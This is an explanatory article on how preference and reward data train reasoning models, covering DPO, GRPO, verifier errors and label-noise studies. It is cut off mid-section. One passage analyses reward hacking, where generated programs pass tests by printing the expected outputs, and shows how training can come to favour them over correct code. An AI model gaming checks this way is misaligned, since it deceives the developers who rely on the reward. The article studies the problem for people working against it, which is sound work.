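# Preference data quality in the training of reasoning models

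## How judgements about answers become training signals

Preference data consists of judgements about a language model's answers. A judgement may identify the better of two answers or mark a single answer as right or wrong. Strictly speaking, only the comparison is a preference, but developers use both kinds in training to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final answer, depend heavily on these judgements, and flaws in the data can pass into the model.

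OpenAI's InstructGPT established the recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2022. People compared answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its scores guided InstructGPT's training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the comparisons directly. Developers of maths and coding models then turned to answers that a program can check. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to his own team's work on the Tülu 3 model in autumn 2024. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RLVR is now the dominant approach for building reasoning models.

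Developers often use these methods one after another on a single model. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, an open reasoning model, on about 2.3 million worked answers, then on 200,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the smaller version's scores after each stage. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, it scored 57.6%, then 62.7%, then 64.6%. On the easier MATH benchmark, its score fell two points after the preference stage and recovered after the last stage. Lambert reports that some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one, but the specialists still go through supervised training and reinforcement learning.

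### A worked solution to imitate

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both, so adding 33 and 20 counts them twice. The answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. An easy mistake is to forget the overlap and answer 53.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fits the common training methods into one scheme. Each method takes some text and computes, for every token in it, the parameter change that would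 make that token more likely. It then multiplies that change by a coefficient, which raises the token's probability if positive and lowers it if negative. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in how they turn a judgement into a coefficient.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the text is a finished solution, here the one that ends in 47, and the coefficient is always 1. The loss, i.e. the quantity that training tries to make small, is

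$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is a sum over the solution's tokens. Suppose the policy has the text "33 + 20" in front of it and gives the minus sign a probability of only 0.2. The loss on that token is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If training lifts the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

This formula doesn't depend on whether the solution is right. If the text ended in 53, the policy would learn 53 just as readily. The judgement has to come earlier, when somebody selects the solutions. For part of Olmo 3's coding data, the developers sampled up to 16 answers per prompt from another model and kept the ones that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

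### The same problem as a preference pair

The prompt, the solution ending in 47 (chosen) and the one ending in 53 (rejected) make up a preference pair. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score any answer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for the whole answer.

The bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

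$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model scores the 47 solution at 1.5 and the 53 solution at 0.5, the formula gives the 47 solution a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.31 here and would be 1.31 if the scores were swapped.

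Training uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A preference for 47 over 53 therefore doesn't establish that 47 is correct, and even two wrong answers can make a valid pair. The label also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert notes that even when annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, developers mostly keep only which answer was rated higher. Meta included the size of the gap in the loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

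A related type, the outcome reward model, learns from single answers marked right or wrong and predicts the probability that an answer is correct. The name causes some confusion because researchers have also used it for Bradley-Terry models trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to produce answers that score higher. The objective also includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without it, the policy could start producing kinds of answer that the reward model no longer scores accurately.

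### The same pair without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective just described, score minus drift penalty, whose best possible policy has a known mathematical form. Solving that form for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

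The awkward term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, which training averages over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

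Term by term:

- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, usually the result of SFT.
- The first fraction compares how likely the 47 solution is under the policy now with how likely it was under the frozen copy.
- The second fraction makes the same comparison for the 53 solution.
- $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays near the frozen copy. With a small $\beta$ the fractions have to move a long way before the loss falls much.
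- $\sigma$ and the logarithm do what they did for the reward model: they turn a difference in scores into a probability, and the probability into a penalty.

Before the first update both fractions equal 1, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, good or bad. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the 47 solution while halving that of the 53 solution, the expression in brackets becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

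Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight that starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to separate them. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this weight out. Since the loss depends on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, it can fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability drops faster.

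### The same problem with only an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the prompt and the final answer, 47, not a stored solution. The policy generates attempts, called rollouts, and a verifier marks each one 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is incorrect.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, turns the marks into coefficients by comparing the rollouts for one prompt with each other. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the coefficient of rollout $i$, its advantage, is

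$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy tries the problem eight times, and two rollouts end in 47, the correct answer. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct rollouts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, within limits on the size of a single update. Training then continues with new rollouts.

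The effect of a mark depends on the other marks in the group. If six of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one earns +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight get the same mark, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that the model has no success to imitate when all eight fail, and no failure to move away from when all eight succeed.

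GRPO can use a trained reward model instead of a program as its verifier. In the original experiments, a reward model scored 64 sampled answers per question. DeepSeek-R1 made the pairing of GRPO with rule-based checks famous. Its developers rewarded a correct final answer and a correct format but, as *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) points out, did not grade the reasoning itself. Every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so RLVR reinforces any line of reasoning that reaches a correct answer, a consequence that *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) states explicitly.

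### Who or what supplies the judgement

For the counting problem a program is enough. Elsewhere developers have several options:

- A crowd worker reads two answers and picks one. This works for qualities that most readers can see, e.g. whether an explanation is clear or polite.
- An expert does the same where an ordinary reader would miss the mistake, as in advanced mathematics or medicine.
- An LLM judge, i.e. a language model with grading instructions, compares or rates the answers. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the developers had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes.
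- A program compares final answers, runs tests on code, or checks that a reply obeys a stated format.

Developers can even label pairs without a judge. For each of Olmo 3's 200,000 pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one of the same family, assuming the large model's answer would be better. This method is cheap and consistent, but nobody would have noticed if an individual label was wrong.

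The choice between these options depends largely on whether the task has an answer key, meaning a stored answer, a set of tests or a fixed rule that a program can use to check the result. Much of mathematics and coding has one, and so do instructions such as "reply in fewer than 100 words". A condolence letter, a summary of a court case or a research plan has none. Tasks within the same subject can also differ. In mathematics, "How many numbers are divisible by 3 or by 5?" has a key, but "explain to a twelve-year-old why we subtract 6" does not.

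*SARL* (2026) describes the dependence on objective answers as a bottleneck for RLVR. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, see learned reward models as a way around it, since these can score answers to questions that have no reference answer. Their survey also reports that these models often become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question, so wider coverage comes with less certain judgements. The Olmo 3 developers combined programs that score checkable tasks with an LLM judge for general chat.

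A reward based on an answer key can still be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish errors in the stored answer from errors in the program that compares answers. If the stored answer to the counting problem were 53 instead of 47, training would suppress the correct rollouts. Even with 47 stored, a checker that accepted only digits would count a rollout ending in "forty-seven" as a failure.

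Judgements also differ in what they cover. An outcome label marks the final answer as right or wrong, while a step label marks one step of the reasoning. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge grades the answer against them.

### One pair, several kinds of quality

Suppose a dataset contains this pair for the counting problem. The chosen answer finds 34 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 7 multiples of both, and concludes that 34 + 20 − 7 = 47. The rejected answer adds 3 and 5 and answers 8. An earlier version of the policy wrote both. The current version almost always takes the right approach, but it still sometimes fails to subtract the overlap and answers 53.

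The label is right because the correct answer is 47, not 8. A crowd worker, an expert, an LLM judge and a program would probably all choose the response that gives 47.

The reasoning in the chosen answer is still flawed. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 6 multiples of 15, but the answer miscounts both, and the errors cancel. An outcome label cannot reveal these errors, but step labels would mark both counts as wrong. SFT would train the policy to imitate the miscounts along with the rest of the answer. In the GRPO example above, such a rollout would receive +1.73 on every token, including the incorrect count of 34.

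The pair is also too easy. A reward model could tell the answers apart by the missing subtraction alone, without being able to count an overlap. In DPO, the policy would soon separate them, and once the gap between their implicit scores (the $\beta$ terms in the loss) reached 4, the weight on the pair would have fallen from 0.5 to about 0.02.

The data is also stale. The current model hardly ever answers 8, so making that answer rarer achieves little, and the pair doesn't include the mistake the model does make. On-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model or a recent version of it, would be more likely to contain the answer 53.

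Fixing one of these faults leaves others in place. Correcting the counts to 33 and 6 makes the chosen answer sound, but the pair is still as easy and as old as before. Replacing the 8 with a fresh 53 makes the comparison harder and more relevant, but the policy still learns that there are 34 multiples of 3.

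## What wrong labels do to training

The label in the last example was correct, and the problem had another cause. Label noise occurs when a label differs from the true judgement, as when someone marks 53 as the better answer. Its three kinds affect training differently.

Random flips happen regardless of content. A tired annotator might click the wrong button on one comparison in five, whatever the two answers look like. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

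$$q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,q^* + \alpha\,(1-q^*)$$

where $q^*$ is the true probability that a judge prefers the first answer and $\alpha$ is the share of flipped labels. If $q^*$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the first answer wins only 74% of the time in the data. Its lead over an even split has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.24, which is a factor of $1-2\alpha$. The lead disappears only when half the labels are flipped.

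Question-dependent errors affect every rollout on a question in the same way, so sampling more rollouts doesn't average them out. If the answer key for the counting problem wrongly lists 53, every rollout on that problem is graded against 53.

Verifier errors are faults in the checker, such as rejecting "forty-seven" when the answer is 47. Tests for code often make the opposite mistake, passing faulty programs because they cover only a few cases. Zhu and Kang consider verifier errors an engineering problem that developers can often fix, and think wrong annotations are more persistent. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about code in *Rate or Fate?*, where they expect tests to become less reliable as problems get harder and as models write more of the tests.

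### How noisy public preference datasets are

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
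| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The flagged labels are only suspected errors, and nobody rechecked them by hand. The two high figures are hard to accept as error rates. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, the factor $1-2\alpha$ would be 0.04 and a reward model would have almost nothing to learn from. Many of the flagged labels probably come from comparisons where sensible people disagree. Pan and colleagues also model each answer separately, but an answer can be the better of two and still look poor on its own.

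The low figures also call for caution, because a language model that consistently favours long answers produces labels that agree with each other, and a program that looks for inconsistent labels could miss the bias. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own remedy, which assumes that a wrong label differs from the labels on similar answers.

### What a reward model loses

That remedy, SelectiveRM, excludes from training the share of the data that fits worst with the data around it. With 20% of the labels deliberately flipped, it cut the reward model's mean squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests. SelectiveRM raised the safety score on three benchmarks, from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268, and from 0.658 to 0.684. Label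 errors therefore affect the policy, although removing some of them brought only modest gains in this test.

Kim and colleagues modify DPO to penalise the policy for being confident about close comparisons. Their method needs an estimate of how divided the judges were. It reduces to ordinary DPO when each pair has a single yes-or-no label, unless the developer softens the labels by hand.

Label noise affects some skills more than others. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate each comparison from −3 to +3. They replaced some of the ratings with random ones and measured how often the model ranked the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

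| Ratings replaced | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% |
| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% |

With half the ratings replaced by random ones, scores fell by 18.5 points on reasoning and 9.2 on hard chat, but by only 1.9 on safety. A random rating reverses the original preference three times in seven, so replacing half the ratings reversed only about 21% of the comparisons.

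The reasoning scores are erratic, however. They recover at 75%, and in a milder test, where Afsharrad and colleagues shifted ratings by a single level, reasoning scores ranged from 72.6% to 88.1% while the overall average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. With only one model and one dataset tested, the finding that reasoning suffers most is tentative.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

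For reinforcement learning there is a more exact account. Rad and colleagues take a single prompt and let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The checker accepts correct answers at a rate TPR (the true positive rate) and wrong answers at a rate FPR (the false positive rate). The difference between them is Youden's index, a measure of diagnostic tests from 1950:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

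A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and a checker that ignores the answer has a $J$ of 0. A negative $J$ means the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

The derivation follows GRPO's own steps. The mean reward over many rollouts is

$$m = \text{TPR}\,(1-p) + \text{FPR}\,p = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

and the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The average advantages are therefore

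$$\hat A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\text{TPR}-m}{s} = \frac{Jp}{s}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{FPR}-m}{s} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{s}$$

The gap between them is $J/s$. To see how this moves $p$, write $p = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the number that training adjusts. Making a wrong answer more likely pushes $z$ up by $1-p$, and making a correct answer more likely pushes it down by $p$. Weighting each push by how often it occurs and by its advantage gives

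$$p(1-p)\,\hat A_{\text{wrong}} - (1-p)\,p\,\hat A_{\text{correct}} = -p(1-p)\frac{J}{s}$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate $\eta$, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. As Rad and colleagues note, the size of $J$ affects only how fast this happens.

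A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6. If the policy solves the counting problem a quarter of the time, as before, the mean reward is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the standard deviation is about 0.497. Correct rollouts then average an advantage of +0.90 and wrong ones −0.30, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under a perfect checker. At this solve rate, the policy therefore learns about 52% as fast as it would with a perfect checker. It still improves even though half of the accepted answers are wrong.

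Rad and colleagues estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but their analysis shows the delay can be longer near the end of training. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the error eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps, as it does under a perfect checker. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Cutting the remaining error tenfold then takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times as many.

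An experiment tested the sign rule by adding noise to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

If a checker flips each mark at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its $J$ is $1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor as for flipped preference pairs. With 40% of marks flipped, $J$ is still 0.2, so training is slow but moves in the right direction. Zhu and Kang cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which models still improved with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random.

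### A wrong answer key turns J negative

If the stored answer is instead the wrong answer 53, no correct rollout matches it, so TPR is 0. FPR is the share of wrong rollouts that end in 53. $J$ is TPR minus FPR, so it is negative if the policy sometimes answers 53.

Suppose the correct answer is 47 but the answer key has 53, and that of eight rollouts, two end in 47, four in 53 and two in 8. Four of the six wrong answers are rewarded and neither correct one is, so FPR is 4/6 and $J$ is −0.67. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each 53 receives an advantage of +1, while each 47 and each 8 receives −1. More training on this question makes the error worse. "Rate, not fate" holds for random label flips at rates below 50% but can fail when the key is wrong.

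If no rollout ever ends in the answer stored as a wrong label, every reward is 0 and the question has no effect. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such a label inactive. They call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it.

A flawed checker can do similar damage even if its $J$ starts out positive. Suppose tests for code accept 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones, and all the accepted wrong programs use the same trick of printing the outputs that the tests expect. The tests always accept programs that use the trick, so these get a higher average reward than correct programs. With a quarter of the programs correct, as in the example above, programs that use the trick would start with an advantage of +1.11, correct programs with an average of +0.90 and all other programs with −0.90. Once those other programs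 have become rare, the mean reward exceeds 0.9 and correct programs start to become less common. By then the tests accept nearly all the remaining wrong programs, so $J$ has fallen from 0.6 to about −0.1. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

The formula for two kinds of answer does not capture this because it gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Rad and colleagues note that the acceptance rates can drift during training, in which case the equation describes only the direction at a given moment.

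### Large gains from random and wrong rewards

In 2025 an experiment appeared to show that the labels hardly mattered. Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math models on rewards that carried no correct information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reuses three of these rewards and defines them exactly:

- The random reward gives each answer a 1 or a 0 by chance.
- The inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones.
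- The third reward gives 1 to any answer that matches a wrong answer on which most of the model's own attempts agreed.

Zhu and Kang report that training on entirely wrong labels raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by up to 24 points. This was within 5 points of the accuracy reached by training on clean labels.

The equation for $J$ cannot explain these gains. A random reward has a $J$ of 0, so it should teach the model nothing, and wrong labels should make the model worse. Something other than the correctness signal must have raised the scores, and researchers have suggested several explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the test questions were already in the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training switches the model into a mode where it recalls memorised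 answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes score changes under random rewards to the training algorithm, GRPO, which clips updates to limit their size. When rewards are random, the clipped updates mainly change how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. This can change a score without adding any information about mathematics.

### What was left after a second check of the labels

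Shao and colleagues built their wrong labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that a checker had marked as incorrect. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of these labels by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared the supposedly wrong labels with that list, and GPT-5 judged any that the program had not matched. The researchers found no errors in a final sample of 100 judgements. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

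Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on this set than when trained with clean labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. These scores were no better than those from training with a reward that checks only whether the answer is in the required box.

Across a series of runs, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang found no noise level low enough to be harmless. The model's reasoning also became shorter, falling on AIME from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 with entirely wrong ones.

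These labels are easy to learn because they came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could already produce them. It received 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the clean ones. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the noisy run was going better.

The model trained on wrong labels still beat the starting model with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Some of the gain that Shao and colleagues reported therefore remains after the correction, but the gap to clean labels on MATH-500 widens from at most 5 points to 9. The correction also suggests that much of the remaining gain comes from learning the answer format.

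Labels with no connection to the problem did more harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answers, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This is surprising if most such labels are inactive. A possible reason is that GRPO heavily rewards rare chance matches. When only one rollout in a group of 16 matches the label, its advantage is +3.87.

#### Algorithms designed to cope with noise

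Zhu and Kang also ran five variants of GRPO with 50% wrong labels. The variants correct biases in the update (Dr. GRPO, TIS and PGFC), skip groups in which all rollouts get the same reward (TIS and DAPO), or change how the algorithm limits updates (DAPO and SAPO). None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean labels.

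PGFC's failure is the most informative because the method corrects rewards using known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true ones. The correction assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate everywhere. It can compensate for random flips at a known rate, but correcting for wrong answer keys requires knowing which questions they affect.

#### Errors that people made

Artificial noise may behave differently from ordinary mistakes, so Zhu and Kang turned to Text2SQL, which means translating a plain-language question into a database query. They drew 600 training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They had to correct 372 items, or 62%.

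Five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were trained on the original and on the corrected items. On a test set with corrected answers, training on the original items gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. PGFC didn't help consistently here either, and left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind. This is the most practical evidence in the dispute because the errors are real and the models are large, though it covers only one task with a small training set.

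### Models that tolerate wrong labels

Results that came out a month later seem to point the other way. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts. They then weakened the supervision in three ways.

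With eight training problems in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by the time its training reward levelled off, after 302 steps. Llama-3.2-3B's reward levelled off after 55 steps, and the model gained 10.8 points. The Llama models needed at least 512 training problems to make meaningful progress on new problems.

**Noisy rewards.** Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as much as 70% of the labels wrong. At 50%, results had already worsened for Llama in those subjects and for Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same at every noise level, so the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

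The last experiment tested two proxy rewards that needed no answer key. Rewarding the model's confidence in its own answer led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's attempts worked only for the Qwen model with extra mathematical training. In science, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its attempts converged on a single output and so agreed with each other.

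The same models tended to fail in all three settings. They differed from the others in reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written steps support the final answer, which Rahman and colleagues measured by having an LLM judge rate each response. In mathematics, many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests memorisation. Llama's mathematics answers were also more varied than Qwen's, which counts against the team's initial suspicion that the failing models produced too little variety.

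To test whether they could repair this, they prepared Llama-3.2-3B in different ways before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on full worked reasoning made the model's reasoning more faithful, while fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did much less. With 70% wrong labels, however, fine-tuning on worked reasoning brought no meaningful improvement unless the model also had further pre-training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Combining the two gave the best results in all three settings. Low faithfulness is therefore a useful warning sign, but the experiment doesn't isolate it as the cause, since both treatments also taught the model a good deal of mathematics.

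### Wrong labels that the model can and cannot produce

Yang and colleagues tested active and inactive label noise separately by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive noise, they replaced the answer with a string that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model was producing at that point in training. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks.

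| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with OLR | Active | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

With 90% inactive labels the model still learned from the few good questions. With 90% active labels it ended below its starting point.

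Between those extremes, the model improved even though active labels were pushing it toward wrong answers on many questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all questions share, because learning to count overlaps on a correctly labelled problem also helps on a mislabelled one. Early in training, accuracy rose almost as fast on mislabelled questions as on correctly labelled ones, but later fell behind.

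The paper's method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), uses that early phase. After a few passes through the data, it replaces a label with the answer that most of the model's rollouts give, if the share of rollouts giving that answer has been rising and the answer has also been the most common one over the training so far. In the run with 50% active noise, the replacement labels were right more than 90% of the time. The gains were largest with 50% wrong labels, at 8.8 points for inactive noise and 6.4 for active noise. The method depends on the model finding the right answer on its own.

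A traditional remedy for wrong labels is to keep only the examples with the smallest loss. This works in ordinary classification, where a small loss suggests a correct label. In GRPO, a small loss often means only that all the rollouts received the same reward, and the method cut the average at 50% active noise from 35.5% to 18.1%.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from making different comparisons. Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of one trained on clean labels, while Rahman and colleagues mostly look at whether the model still improves. A model can improve and still fall short of one trained on better labels. In Yang and colleagues' results, the model trained with 50% active noise scored 10.7 points above its starting point but 9 points below the run with 10% inactive noise.

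The studies also used "noise" for different things.

| Study | Where the wrong labels or rewards came from | Share wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Random flips of the reward | Up to 40% | Still improves |
| Shao and colleagues | The model's wrong answers, some of them actually correct | Nominally 100% | Within 5 points of clean labels |
| Zhu and Kang | The same answers after a second check | 10% to 100% | 1.5 to 9.8 points below clean labels |
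| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most frequent wrong answer | Up to 90% | Qwen improves at 70% in maths and science; other pairings worsen at 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, active | Wrong answers the model is currently giving | 10% to 90% | Below the starting point at 90% |

The sign of $J$ accounts for part of this pattern. Suppose a share $g$ of the questions has a wrong key and the rest have a perfect one. If a share $h$ of the wrong rollouts on the bad questions matches the key, the average over all questions is

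$$\bar J = (1-g) - g\,h$$

With half the keys wrong, this average stays positive unless every wrong rollout matches the key. With 70% wrong, it is positive only when $h$ is below 0.43, and with 90%, only when $h$ is below 0.11. So a model can plausibly improve at 70% and decline at 90%, as Yang and colleagues' model did. The average is only a rough guide because questions differ in how strongly they move the shared parameters, which may be one reason Llama and Qwen have different breaking points.

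When every answer key is wrong, $J$ is zero or negative on every question, and the theory predicts that accuracy will stall or decline. Zhu and Kang's model still scored higher on single attempts than it did before training. The theory doesn't cover gains from learning the answer format, and the predicted decline may not show after only a few passes through the data.

Developers therefore learn more from the source of wrong labels than from their percentage. Random marking errors make training take more computation. When a wrong answer key matches a mistake the model already makes, training reinforces that mistake, and correcting the key was the most reliable remedy in these experiments.

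## Correct answers and correct reasoning steps

Comparing a solution's final answer with a correct answer key doesn't check its reasoning. In the counting problem, a solution that found 34 multiples of 3 instead of 33 still arrived at 47. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first mistake in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two sets that reach olympiad level. These models are now old, but all of them made more such mistakes on harder problems.

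### What makes a step correct

Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid inference, a misunderstood concept, or a gap in justification that affects the solution's validity. They label only the first wrong step. The correctness of later steps is hard to define, because a solution that wrongly finds x = 2 can continue with valid algebra.

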